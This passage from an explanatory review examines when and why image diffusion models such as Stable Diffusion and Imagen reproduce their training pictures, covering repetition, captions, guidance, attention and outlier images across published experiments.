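López Amado, Fumero and Locatello tested the effect of repeating images from CIFAR-10 in *From Modes to Memories* (September 2026). They chose 64 pictures that had no near-duplicates in the dataset and repeated eight at each of eight levels: 2, 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 copies. The other pictures remained in the set, which grew from 50,000 to 62,616 entries. The model had no captions or labels, so a prompt could not single out a picture.

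Of 50,000 outputs, 16,605 (33%) were copies of one of the 64 repeated pictures, which made up only 20% of the training entries. As with the duplicate counts for Stable Diffusion, the repeated pictures were copied more often than their share of the training set would predict.

For comparison, López Amado and colleagues used an earlier OpenAI model with the same design and training data but no added duplicates. In a separate test, they found no copies among its outputs under the one-third rule. That rule misses copies of pictures that have near-duplicates in the training set, and they note that the pictures this model does reproduce belong to groups of near-duplicates that occur naturally in CIFAR-10.

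The two models were not perfectly matched. On pictures outside the training set, the new model's loss was 1% to 4.5% higher than the released model's, and the new model also had a wider gap between its training loss and its loss on such pictures. López Amado and colleagues therefore call the released model a reference rather than an exact control. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain why a third of the outputs were copies, especially since they copied the 64 pictures that the researchers had chosen to repeat.

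Apart from the copies, the model still made good pictures. Its FID was 4.70 after López Amado and colleagues removed the copies, compared with 3.90 for the released model. With the copies left in, the FID rose to 26.46 because the same few dozen pictures kept recurring, which reduced variety.

A smaller experiment from the same study was better controlled and shows more clearly how copying grows with repetition. López Amado and colleagues trained two models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and added a different group of 144 pictures to each, with 1 to 32 copies of each picture. Each model therefore served as a control for the pictures added to the other. They generated 100,000 outputs from each model, and neither model copied any picture added only to the other.

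Pictures with up to four copies almost never appeared, averaging at most 0.25 appearances per 100,000 outputs in every group. Pictures with eight copies appeared between 1.3 and 13.6 times on average, depending on the dataset, and every picture with 16 or more copies appeared at least once. If appearances had been proportional to the number of copies, a picture with four copies would have appeared about 35 times and one with eight copies about 70 times.

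The two experiments suggest a threshold below which copies have little effect on the outputs and above which they have a more than proportional effect. The threshold of about eight copies applies only to this setup, where eight copies made up 1/1,400 of the training entries. Stable Diffusion reproduced images that made up less than a millionth of its training data, but it had a prompt pointing towards them.

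López Amado and colleagues also measured how stable a picture is under repeated denoising. They passed it through the denoiser many times at a fixed noise setting, feeding each output back in. The highest noise level at which the picture survives is called its critical scale. In the larger experiment, the median critical scale was 0.14 for pictures that occurred once, about the same as for pictures the model had never seen. It was 1.04 for pictures with eight copies and 1.43 for those with 800, only 1.38 times as high.

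The weights in the perfect denoiser's formula explain why further copies add so little. At a picture with m copies, those copies have a total weight of m. If the N other entries all lay at a distance d from it, their total weight would be N · exp(−d² / 2σ²). The two are equal when

σ = d / √(2 ln(N/m))

and above roughly this noise level, the other pictures pull the result away. The number of copies enters through a logarithm and then a square root, so with about 62,000 other entries, going from 8 copies to 800 raises σ by a factor of only 1.4. Doubling the distance doubles it.

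The trained network stopped recovering its repeated pictures at 15% to 19% of the noise level that the perfect denoiser could withstand, so the formula describes the trend better than the values. The formula also describes only how much noise the network can recover a picture from. How often a picture appears in the outputs depends much more on the number of copies, because each copy makes a run starting from pure noise more likely to end at that picture.

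In an earlier experiment, Nasr and colleagues inserted pictures of pure random noise, called canaries, into a training set different numbers of times. They measured each canary's exposure, which compares the model's loss on it with the loss on similar noise pictures left out of training. The maximum exposure in this test was 10 bits, which means the canary had the lowest loss out of about a thousand pictures. Some canaries reached this maximum after only two insertions. Exposure didn't rise steadily with further insertions, possibly because some noise pictures are harder to learn than others.

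The canaries show that a model may need little repetition to store a detectable trace of a picture. But exposure depends only on the loss, so it doesn't measure whether the model would ever output the picture. The canaries are also random noise, which is very unlike a photograph, and this difference may have contributed as much to the result as the repetition did.

Duplication can make it harder to tell from a picture's loss whether a model trained on it. When Nasr and colleagues tried to identify a model's CIFAR-10 training pictures, the most difficult ones were all duplicates. The attack relies on the loss changing when a picture is left out of training, and it changes little if an identical copy remains.

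Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, gives similar results. Somepalli and colleagues found in 2023 that dataset similarity rose with the amount of duplication on both datasets they used. Light duplication did not affect FID, but heavier duplication made it worse as the outputs grew less varied. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers repeat chosen portraits while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 to control how strongly the model memorizes them, and then test a remedy. They note that with few repetitions it becomes unclear which training picture the model has memorized, so they also measure similarity to the whole training set.

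### Many repeated pictures are never copied

The search by Nasr and colleagues recovered fewer than 0.1% of the heavily duplicated pictures it covered. Their strict criteria may have excluded some copies. But even if the true number of copies were a hundred times higher, the model would have copied fewer than 3% of these pictures.

Webster and colleagues found the same unevenness at the top of the ranking. Some of the highly duplicated pictures they tried came out differently each time, and others led to images that were close to the original but not exact copies. They estimate that about 700 million of the two billion pictures in this part of LAION are duplicates, so if repetition alone were enough, copying would be much more frequent than anyone has found.

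They conclude that the number of duplicates is only one of several factors, and suspect that the copies' captions also matter. Somepalli and colleagues went further in 2023 and argued that duplication cannot explain much of the replication they saw. Their finding is compatible with the CIFAR-10 experiments, because repetition can have a large effect on whether a model reproduces a chosen picture even if the number of copies is a poor guide to which of many repeated pictures it will reproduce.

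### Copying pictures that occur only once

Copying can also occur without repetition. In a 2022 study, Somepalli and colleagues trained models on 300 and 3,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA and compared them with a model trained on the full set of 30,000. Most outputs of the model trained on 300 portraits were extremely similar to a training picture, and the one trained on 3,000 occasionally made obvious copies, although both small sets were unlikely to contain duplicates. The full set did contain some near-duplicates, but its model made no obvious copies among 10,000 outputs. Its outputs were no closer to the training pictures than those pictures were to each other.

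Somepalli and colleagues found no significant copying by a model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of over a million labelled photographs, when they generated 1,000 images in each of 100 categories. The model was similar to Stable Diffusion in size and training method, but Stable Diffusion was trained on captions instead of category labels, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the uneven repetition of images in LAION.

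Fine-tuning on a small dataset also causes copying, even in a model already trained on billions of pictures. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs from ten ImageNet categories, all with the caption "a picture". When they adjusted all the weights of its denoising network, 22% of outputs were copies with 400 training photographs, 2.9% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 2,000.

This dependence on dataset size made it difficult for Marion and Wu to study both behaviours in one model. Even on CIFAR-10, they struggled to find a setup where the model first produced reasonably good images and later memorized training images within a feasible amount of training.

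### How training length and dataset size stand in for repetition

A small dataset resembles a repeated picture because the model sees each picture more often. If training runs for S steps, with B pictures in each step, and the dataset has N entries, a picture with m copies appears about

m · S · B / N

times. Adding copies, training for longer and shrinking the dataset all raise this number. A picture that occurs once among 100 entries appears as often as one that occurs 100 times among 10,000.

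López Amado and colleagues trained models for the same number of steps on sets of 100 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with each picture included once in its set. Training on the smallest sets repeated every picture thousands of times, and most of the resulting models' outputs were copies. In most of their experiments, Gu and colleagues instead fixed the number of passes through the dataset, so every picture appeared equally often whatever the size of the set.

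| Study | Pictures in training set | Times each picture appeared | Outputs that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| López Amado and colleagues | 100 and 500 | 19,200 and 3,840 | 52–100% |
| López Amado and colleagues | 2,000 | 960 | 4 in 50,000 |
| López Amado and colleagues | 10,000 | 192 | None found |
| Gu and colleagues | 1,000 | 40,000 | 92% |
| Gu and colleagues | 2,000 | 40,000 | 61% |
| Gu and colleagues | 5,000 | 40,000 | About 10% |
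| Gu and colleagues | 50,000 | 12,000 | None found |

In the first three rows, copying falls as pictures appear less often, but the datasets also grow, so either change could be responsible. Gu and colleagues kept the number of appearances at 40,000 per picture, and copying still fell from 92% to about 10% as the dataset grew from 1,000 pictures to 5,000. The number of appearances matters, but it isn't enough on its own to predict copying.

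The portrait experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues support the same conclusion. When every step used the whole training set, larger sets took longer to memorize, which rules out a fixed number of appearances per picture as the trigger for copying. Their runs with 512 pictures in each step alone would suggest such a trigger, because copying was delayed by about 300 steps per training picture, or roughly 150,000 appearances of each one, whatever the size of the set. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) independently found that a larger training set delays memorization. Doubling the network's width roughly halved the time before copying began in the experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues.

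Copying seems to depend on how much a picture counts relative to the rest of the dataset. A picture with m copies among N entries contributes m/N of the training loss. Enlarging the dataset lowers this share for every picture, while repeating one picture raises its share and slightly lowers the others'. Training for longer leaves the shares unchanged but gives the network more time to fit even pictures with small shares.

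This suggests a way to extend the theory of Bonnaire and colleagues, which gives the whole dataset a single memorization time. If the training time needed to copy a picture is inversely proportional to the picture's share of the loss, a model would copy a picture that appears 100 times in the training set about 100 times sooner than one that appears once. A developer could then stop training well before the model copied most of the dataset but after it had begun copying the most repeated pictures. This seems to be roughly what happened with Stable Diffusion.

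None of these experiments tests that rule directly, but two of them together fit it. Gu and colleagues trained a model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using each one 12,000 times, and found no copies in the outputs they checked. López Amado and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which pictures with 16 copies each appeared only about 2,700 times during training, yet all of them turned up in the outputs. The other pictures appeared about 170 times each. The networks and the numbers of outputs differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would repeat pictures different numbers of times in one training set and record when the model first copies each one.

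## Why are some repeated images copied and others not?

A text-to-image model trains on pairs of images and captions. An image that appears many times on the web may have the same caption each time or different ones. Models seem to copy a repeated image much more readily when its caption is repeated too.

### Captions shared by the copied pictures

In 2023, Somepalli and colleagues searched eight million consecutive entries in LAION for groups of near-identical pictures. They linked any two pictures with an SSCD score above 0.7 and kept the groups with at least 250 members, which left about 50 groups and 45,000 pictures in total. They measured how similar the captions in each group were, then gave 40 captions from each to Stable Diffusion. Version 1.4 closely reproduced the pictures in some groups, but only where the captions were also similar. Every group had hundreds of copies, so repetition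 alone was not enough to cause copying.

In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) searched the captions of the two million most-duplicated pictures for prompts that made Stable Diffusion reproduce a picture exactly, then measured what share of each copied picture's duplicates had the same caption. This share was significantly higher than for other pictures drawn at random from the same two million.

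Both results are correlations. To isolate the effect of the caption, researchers have to assign the captions themselves.

### Repeating the picture, the caption or both

Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on two small datasets. One was Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten ImageNet categories. It has no captions, so they generated some with a captioning model called BLIP. The other was a random sample of 10,000 LAION pictures with their original captions. Each model trained for 100,000 steps with 16 pictures per step, so each LAION picture appeared about 160 times if none was duplicated in the dataset. They then generated 4,000 images from each model, using the same kind of captions as in training.

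A data duplication factor controlled repetition. At a factor of 5, a repeated picture was five times as likely to be drawn in training as an ordinary one. In full duplication, the repeated picture always had the same caption, while in partial duplication its caption varied among 20 that BLIP generated for it.

On the LAION pictures, dataset similarity (the score that 5% of outputs exceed) was 0.638 without duplication. Full duplication at a factor of 5 raised it to 0.663, while partial duplication lowered it to 0.576. On Imagenette, full duplication at the same factor made the outputs more similar to the training pictures than those pictures were to each other, but partial duplication did not. Under partial duplication, similarity kept falling as the factor increased, though FID became moderately worse.

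In the LAION comparison, the style of the captions changed along with their variety, because full duplication used the original web captions and partial duplication used BLIP's. The Imagenette comparison avoids this problem because all its captions came from BLIP.

The formula for the perfect denoiser doesn't explain why varied captions help. If 20 captions belong only to one picture, the best guess for each caption is still that picture. The benefit must come from the limits of real training. At a duplication factor of 5, a repeated LAION picture appeared at most 800 times, so if training drew evenly from 20 captions, each pairing of picture and caption appeared at most 40 times. A picture that occurred once kept the same caption in all 160 of its appearances. The model therefore had fewer chances to learn any one pairing for the repeated picture, even though it saw that picture more often.

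In one series of models trained on the LAION pictures with full duplication, similarity rose until the duplication factor reached 10 and then fell. Somepalli and colleagues don't explain the fall, but the fixed length of training may be responsible. If a tenth of the pictures had a factor of 20, for example, the other nine tenths would appear only about a third as often as they would without duplication. The model might then copy the ordinary pictures less without copying the repeated ones much more, since it already copied those. The fall doesn't show that a picture becomes less likely to be copied when it occurs more than ten times.

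The content of a picture also matters. In the LAION model trained without duplication, outputs had higher similarity scores when their closest training picture was simple, as measured by the variety of its pixel values or the size of its JPEG file. The correlations with complexity were −0.32 and −0.29. Some of this effect may be an artefact, because SSCD gives false matches on simple textures. But simplicity could help explain why a model copies one of two equally common pictures and not the other.

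### Which captions lead back to a picture

Somepalli and colleagues compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory. To test the idea, they fine-tuned models on the same Imagenette pictures with four kinds of caption:

- a fixed caption, "An image", for every picture
- a class caption, which added the name of the category
- a descriptive caption written by BLIP for each picture
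- a random caption of six tokens, different for each picture and unrelated to it

The fixed caption led to the least copying and the descriptive captions to the most. Random captions were at least as distinctive as descriptive ones but led to less copying, so Somepalli and colleagues concluded that captions promote copying most when they are both specific and related to the picture's content. However, the model with descriptive captions also had the best FID, at 17.7, while the other three scored about 40 or worse. It may have copied more because it learned the dataset better, or the copying itself may have improved its FID.

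Gu and colleagues found that labels can increase copying even when they are unrelated to the pictures. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with category labels in place of captions, and random labels caused about as much copying as the true ones. Copying increased with the number of different labels. With 5,000 training pictures, about 10% of outputs were copies when every picture had the same label, and more than 90% were copies when there were 1,000 random labels. When they gave each of the 50,000 pictures in the full dataset its own label, copying rose from zero to over 65%.

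This is what the perfect denoiser would do. With 5,000 pictures and 1,000 random labels, each label belongs to about five pictures, so the model averages over only those five. The formula is the same whether or not they have anything in common.

The two studies probably disagree because their models processed labels differently. Gu and colleagues trained the layer that turns each label into numbers, so the model could learn a distinct code for any label. In their main experiments, Somepalli and colleagues froze Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which had never learned to represent strings of random tokens usefully. When they also trained the encoder, copying increased with every kind of caption, especially random and descriptive ones. Models seem to link an image more easily to a caption that relates to its content, but this relation matters less when the encoder can be trained.

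Even a rough caption can increase copying by narrowing the set of pictures that fit the prompt. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, adding the category name to the caption "a picture" raised copying from 22% to 47% with 400 photographs, and from 2.9% to 11% with 1,000. There were ten categories, so each name reduced the number of pictures that fit the prompt to about a tenth.

### Repeated words and template copies

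Captions can also overlap in only a few words. In *Memory Triggers*, Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) studied about 70,000 LAION pictures whose captions mention Van Gogh. They grouped the pictures by appearance, listed the most common words in each group's captions, and put those words into new prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the prompt "Van Gogh starry night", 65% of 500 outputs closely resembled *The Starry Night*. With a nonsense sentence about a rubber wader under a starry night, which didn't name the artist, 36% still did.

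Copying seems to depend on how exclusively the words are associated with one picture, as well as how often they occur. About 52% of the captions that contain both "almond" and "blossoming" belong to groups of Van Gogh pictures, and prompts with those two words can produce something like his painting even without his name. Only 2% of the captions that contain "sunflowers" belong to such groups, and prompts usually have to include his name to produce a similar result. These percentages are not copying rates, because Naseh and colleagues set a different similarity threshold by hand for each group and the matches may include imitations of style.

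A few shared words also help explain template copies. These reproduce a training picture except for one region that varies, such as the floor in the flooring company's room. Webster found that such pictures have rather few near-duplicates when compared whole, but probably very many when the floor is masked out. Their captions follow the same pattern and differ mainly in the product name. The room and the wording are therefore heavily repeated, even though no complete picture or caption is.

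### How guidance amplifies a memorized picture

Text-to-image models usually run the denoiser twice at every step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅. The sampler combines the two noise estimates:

ε̂ = f(xₜ, t, ∅) + g · [f(xₜ, t, c) − f(xₜ, t, ∅)]

This method is called classifier-free guidance. The term in square brackets is the prompt's contribution. The guidance scale g, often about 7, amplifies it so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

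Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that the prompt's contribution is unusually large for memorized prompts. They measured its size for 500 memorized prompts from Webster's collection and 2,000 ordinary prompts. This measure separated the two groups with a score of 0.960 (0.5 is chance) after one step of one generation. It caught 76% of the memorized prompts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary ones. Averaging over ten steps and 32 generations raised the share caught to 98.8%.

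The theory of the perfect denoiser suggests why. At the first step, the denoiser's best guess without a prompt is close to the mean of all the training pictures. With an ordinary prompt, its best guess is roughly the average of the many pictures that fit the prompt, which usually isn't very far from that mean. With a prompt tied to one picture, its best guess is that picture, which is generally farther from the mean.

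Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, turned this into a mathematical account. Let x* be the training picture and μ the mean of the training data, both in Stable Diffusion's compressed representation. They proved that if the loss on a picture and its caption is low enough, the prompted guess is very likely to be close to x* even at the first step. The unprompted guess is close to μ, so guidance combines them into approximately

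μ + g(x* − μ)

If one of the numbers in the representation has a mean of 0 and a value of 0.2 in the training picture, a guidance scale of 7.5 pushes the estimate to 1.5. The sampler makes the next step's input from this exaggerated estimate. From then on, even the unprompted guess moves towards the training picture, because the input already contains traces of that picture.

Kim and colleagues tested this account by running Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 446 prompts whose training pictures were available. For the 135 prompts that produced at least one copy in 20 tries, the prompted guess at the first step was closer to the training picture than for the others. This also fits Webster's observation that copies are already recognisable after a single denoising step, when other prompts give only a blur. But the proof assumes a low loss on one picture-caption pair and doesn't explain what causes it.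 The loss could be low because the picture and its caption are repeated in the training data.

Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, showed that copying depends heavily on the early steps of generation. They started generation without guidance and turned it on later. With one memorized prompt, turning guidance on at time step 779 or earlier (time counts down from about 1,000) produced the training image, while turning it on one step later, at 759, produced a new one. They call the region where guidance leads to the copy an attraction basin. The prompt's contribution drops sharply as generation leaves this region, at a time that depends on the prompt and the seed.

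The prompt's large contribution may still be more of a symptom than a cause. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, tested this with a method that changes how the network attends to the prompt. The method alters both the size and the direction of the prompt's contribution, so they applied each change separately. The average SSCD score fell from 0.547 to 0.499 when they changed only the size, and to 0.343 when they changed only the direction. This shows that their method works mainly by changing direction, but reducing the size more than their method does might still prevent more copying.

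### Which parts of the prompt carry the picture?

Researchers agree that the prompt steers a memorized generation unusually strongly, but they disagree about which part of the prompt is responsible. Stable Diffusion's text encoder splits a prompt into tokens and produces 77 vectors: one for a beginning marker, one for each token, one for an end marker, and padding for the rest. The encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so the beginning marker's vector contains no information about the prompt, while the end marker's vector can summarize all of it. For each part of the developing image, the model uses cross-attention to assign these vectors weights that add up to 100%.

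Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, compared these weights for memorized and ordinary prompts. With ordinary prompts, the beginning marker received over 80% of the attention on average, and its share grew as the picture took shape. The network apparently needs the text less and less once the main contents are in place. With memorized prompts, much of the attention stayed on a few other tokens until the end. Ren and colleagues measured the spread of attention by its entropy,

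E = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

where aᵢ is the average share of token i. Towards the end of generation, entropy is higher for memorized prompts. This may seem odd when attention is fixed on a few tokens, but ordinary prompts have by then put nearly everything on a single one.

Which tokens received more attention also depended on the kind of copy. For exact copies, Ren and colleagues found more attention on the end marker and padding, which summarise the whole caption. For template copies, the model relied more on the words that the captions shared. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) supports part of this. It found no extra attention on the end marker for template copies, and less than usual in the early steps. But for exact copies, it also found sharp peaks on several other tokens, often higher than the peak on the end marker and at positions that differed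 from prompt to prompt.

The output doesn't necessarily depend on the parts of the input that receive the most attention. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested dependence directly by changing the encoded prompt. They used 458 prompts that made Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce exact copies, and compared each new output with the one from the unchanged prompt.

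| Change to the encoded prompt | SSCD score against the original output |
|---|---|
| Blank the end marker | 0.95 |
| Replace the padding with copies of the end marker | 0.85 |
| Blank the words | 0.42 |
| Blank the padding | 0.07 |
| Blank the end marker and the padding, leaving the words | 0.04 |

The padding matters so much because version 1.4 fills unused positions by repeating the end marker, which summarizes the prompt. All the memorized prompts that Kim and No examined were shorter than 40 tokens, so each was padded with more than 30 near-copies of its summary. They argue that this repetition causes memorization by making the model rely too heavily on the summary.

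Kim and No's results are compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that a few trigger tokens can control copying. In one prompt about mountain goats, changing "goats" to "sheep" and deleting the full stop prevented the copy, while larger changes elsewhere did not. Because the encoder processes text from left to right, changing a word also alters the end marker and all the padding after it. But Kim and No go too far in calling the influence of the word vectors minimal. Blanking the words lowered the score to 0.42, below the 0.5 threshold they use for memorization. They also tested only exact copies. Joo and colleagues found template copies in 39% of 144 outputs from DeepFloyd IF, which uses a different text encoder, so template copying doesn't require CLIP's padding.

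Researchers disagree most sharply about why later versions of Stable Diffusion copy less. Webster found 71 exact copies and 45 template copies with version 1, but only 4 and 21 with version 2. Webster attributes the fall in exact copies to removing duplicates before training, as do Somepalli and colleagues. Kim and No attribute it mainly to a new text encoder that no longer pads prompts with the end marker.

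Both explanations predict a larger drop in exact copies than in template copies. Removing duplicates misses pictures that differ in one region, and changing the padding would have less effect on copies that depend on shared words. The developers made both changes at once, so comparing the two versions can't separate their effects. Kim and No showed that the padding carries the memorized picture in version 1.4, but a model trained without that padding might have stored the picture some other way. Training two models on the same data with different padding would settle the question.

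How the denoising network stores a memorized picture also varies from picture to picture. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that switching off two units in a cross-attention layer stopped the model from reproducing a template for iPhone cases, but that the most strongly memorized prompts depended on many units across several layers. The model can also reproduce a memorized picture without its original caption. In *Finding DoRI* (2025), researchers started from random points far from the caption in the space of encoded prompts and adjusted them until the model produced the picture.

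## Do unusual images and out-of-distribution prompts make copying more likely?

Google's Imagen reproduced three pictures that each occurred only once in its training set, so repetition can't explain every copy. All three were among the pictures least like the rest. Discussions of such cases often conflate three claims: that models memorize outlier images more readily than ordinary ones, that rare or oddly specific prompts trigger copies, and that a model falls back on stored pictures when a prompt is unlike its training captions. Fair evidence supports a limited version of the claim about images, but nobody seems to have tested the claim about unfamiliar prompts directly.

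### Searching for copies of outlier images

The three pictures come from an experiment by Nasr and colleagues, who wanted to find copies of pictures without duplicates and expected outliers to be the most exposed. They converted every training picture x to a CLIP vector and gave it an outlier score, which is its average distance to its 1,000 nearest neighbours x₁, …, x₁₀₀₀ in the training set:

s(x) = (1/1000) · Σⱼ d(x, xⱼ)

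CLIP vectors mainly reflect what a picture shows, so a high score indicates an unusual subject or style more than unusual pixel values. A picture with a high score can still have duplicates, because even a hundred exact copies, each at distance zero, lower its average distance by only about a tenth.

They then ran their usual attack on the captions of the top-scoring pictures. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 pictures with the highest scores, and Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its top 10,000. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's much higher capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. All three should increase copying, but the two systems differ in all of them, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Google has not released Imagen's training data, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

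Three copies in 500 is a rate of 0.6%, but with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.7%. A bigger problem is that the test had no control group of ordinary pictures that also occurred only once, so it is unclear whether 0.6% is high. Even if 500 such controls had produced no copies, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three copies fell among the outliers by luck. The only available comparison is with the 1,000 most-duplicated pictures in Imagen's training data. Imagen reproduced 2.3% of those, about four times the rate for the outliers.

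The search that found no copied outliers in Stable Diffusion was also too small to show clearly that the model copies outliers less often than duplicates, let alone that it never copies them. The same attack had recovered only 94 of 350,000 heavily duplicated pictures. At that rate, 10,000 pictures would yield fewer than three copies on average, and there would be about a 7% chance of finding none. Webster took the result to mean that anomaly detection doesn't find memorized pictures. That is fair practical advice for anyone looking for copies, but it doesn't settle whether a picture's isolation from the rest of the training data makes copying more likely.

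The experiment also does not separate the effect of an unusual image from that of an unusual caption. The outlier score depends only on the image, but the attack prompts the model with the caption, and an unusual image may well have an unusual caption. If no other training image has that caption, it could lead the model to reproduce the original even if the image is ordinary.

### Why unusual pictures are easy to detect

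Outliers stand out more clearly in tests of membership, where the task is only to tell whether a picture was in the training set. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, so about half of the models had trained on any given picture. For each picture, they fitted one bell curve to the losses of the models that had trained on it and another to the losses of the models that had not. To test a new model, they checked which curve better fit its loss on the picture. The easiest pictures to detect looked extremely unlike the rest of CIFAR-10, even more so than the outliers earlier research had identified for classifiers.

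The likely reason is that the network learns little about an outlier from other training pictures. If a developer leaves out one of many photographs of ships on blue water, the network can still denoise it well because it has learned from the others. Leaving out the only picture of its kind noticeably raises the loss on that picture.

Training on a picture can noticeably change a model's loss on it without making the model able to copy it. The test worked best at time steps 50 to 300 out of 1,000, where the noise hasn't yet hidden the whole picture. A model may remove that noise slightly better because it trained on the picture, yet still be unable to produce the picture from pure noise.

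In *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) compared a membership score with their own measure of memorization, using models trained on 6,000 portraits. The two measures tended to rise together, but imperfectly, and the researchers concluded that some portraits outside the training set were more "memorized" than some inside it. This is possible because they measured how easily a model can be made to produce a given picture, and a model may easily produce a typical face it never trained on. They also point out that the loss at which a model can reproduce a picture varies from picture to picture. A model may therefore fail to copy one picture whose loss is low enough to reveal that it was in the training set, yet copy another whose loss is higher.

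### Planting outliers in a training set

López Amado and colleagues provide the best test of the difference between storing an outlier and producing it. They added pictures from four sources to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with up to 32 copies of each added picture. In order of increasing strangeness, the sources were unused CIFAR-10 photographs, photographs of other subjects from the related CIFAR-100 collection, house numbers from SVHN, and colourised handwritten digits from MNIST. They adjusted the added pictures to match the image statistics of CIFAR-10, so the digits would not stand out merely because of, say, their brightness.

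For each picture, they measured the critical scale, the highest noise setting at which repeated denoising still returns the picture. They counted a picture as stored if its critical scale exceeded that of 95% of pictures from the same source that neither model had trained on. This comparison matters because a strange picture might have an unusual critical scale even in a model never trained on it.

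| Source of the added pictures | Copies needed for storage to be detectable | Copies needed to appear in 100,000 outputs | Share of never-generated pictures that were detectably stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | About 8 | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | About 8 | 22.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 4 | About 8 | 48.6% |
| Colourised MNIST digits | 1 | About 8 | 88.2% |

The models could store a handwritten digit from a single copy, but the digits needed about as many copies as ordinary photographs before they appeared in the outputs. The percentages in the last column are rough because each source supplied at most 72 of the added pictures, and 5% would pass the test by chance.

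These results fit the theory that isolation makes a picture easier to recover but doesn't make generation more likely to reach it. They apply to models without captions, where nothing directs generation towards a particular picture. In a text-to-image model, a prompt can do that, so an outlier that would almost never appear by chance might appear readily. This could be what happened with Imagen's three pictures.

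### What makes a picture isolated?

A picture that looks strange to a person may still resemble many others in the training set. Merger and Goldt trained models on a mixture of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and the models memorized the digits less than the photographs. Digits look much alike, so each had many near neighbours in this mixture. The experiment by López Amado and colleagues instead used a small number of digits among thousands of photographs, and the digits were the easiest pictures to memorize.

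Merger and Goldt found the same pattern within CIFAR-10. Pictures of aeroplanes and ships, which often share a blue background, lie closer together than pictures of cars and trucks, and the models copied them less. The models also copied CelebA portraits with hats more than those without hats, which varied less.

Part of this pattern could come from how Merger and Goldt counted copies. An output that differs slightly from its source easily passes the one-third rule if the source is isolated, but may fail it if the source has close neighbours. To check for such effects, they replaced the outputs with real photographs from outside the training set. Those photographs were not unusually close to isolated training pictures, so the layout of the data alone doesn't produce the pattern. The rule could still miss some inexact copies where training pictures are close together.

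Isolation had less effect on copying as Merger and Goldt enlarged the training set. Their CIFAR-10 model with the smallest training set, 1,000 pictures, copied a great deal, and models trained on more pictures copied less. Copying lasted longest among isolated pictures, so a web-scale model might still copy a few extremely isolated ones, but these small experiments can't show how many.

An earlier study found that models can also make new pictures in sparse regions. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, steered models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet towards unusual outputs. They described each category by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its pictures' features, f(x), in an image-recognition network. Apart from terms that don't depend on the picture, its "hardness" is

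H(x) = ½ (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

which grows as the picture moves away from the centre of its category. At every step of generation, they pushed the image towards higher hardness. Pushing too hard ruined the pictures, so they added a second push towards images that another network judged to be real. The results were unusual but realistic, and Sehwag and colleagues found no sign that the models were returning memorized training pictures from these regions.

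This is evidence against the idea that a model can only produce copies where training data are sparse. But the steering changes the path of generation, which might itself move the output away from a stored picture. Somepalli and colleagues found in 2022 that ImageNet models generally copy little, so this test had less copying to detect than a test on a text-to-image model would have had.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models took longer to memorize datasets of artificial strings when those datasets contained more rare combinations. The delay was longest when the rarity was in a string's overall category rather than its small details. Just before copying took over, the models went through a period of producing too many common features and too few rare ones. The researchers found a similar period in portraits. These results count against a general rule that models reproduce outliers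 first, which would predict earlier copying in datasets with more rare items. They are still compatible with the finding that a finished model can store an isolated picture after a single copy.

### Simple pictures and pictures that different models copy

In fine-tuning experiments by Somepalli and colleagues, the pictures that models copied without duplication also tended to be simple. Similarity scores had correlations of −0.32 and −0.29 with two measures of complexity. These correlations are far too strong to be chance in thousands of outputs, but each measure accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the scores. The correlation also appeared in models trained with duplicates, and was stronger when captions were repeated along with the pictures.

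A simple picture can still be an outlier. For example, an oddly shaped logo on a white background has little detail but may have no close neighbours in the training set. The correlations therefore don't refute the claim about outliers, but they make it harder to equate being easily copied with looking strange.

These findings seem to conflict with the CIFAR-10 results, where models copied ships and aeroplanes with plain blue backgrounds less than cars and trucks. The conflict may come partly from how copying is measured. SSCD falsely matches simple textures, which makes plain pictures look more copied. The one-third rule makes them look less copied, because a plain picture usually has many close neighbours. Measuring the same outputs both ways would show how much of the disagreement is real.

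Ma and colleagues compared whole datasets of portraits and found little relation between a dataset's complexity and how much of it the models memorized. But portraits are fairly similar, and a dataset's overall complexity may not reflect large differences between its pictures.

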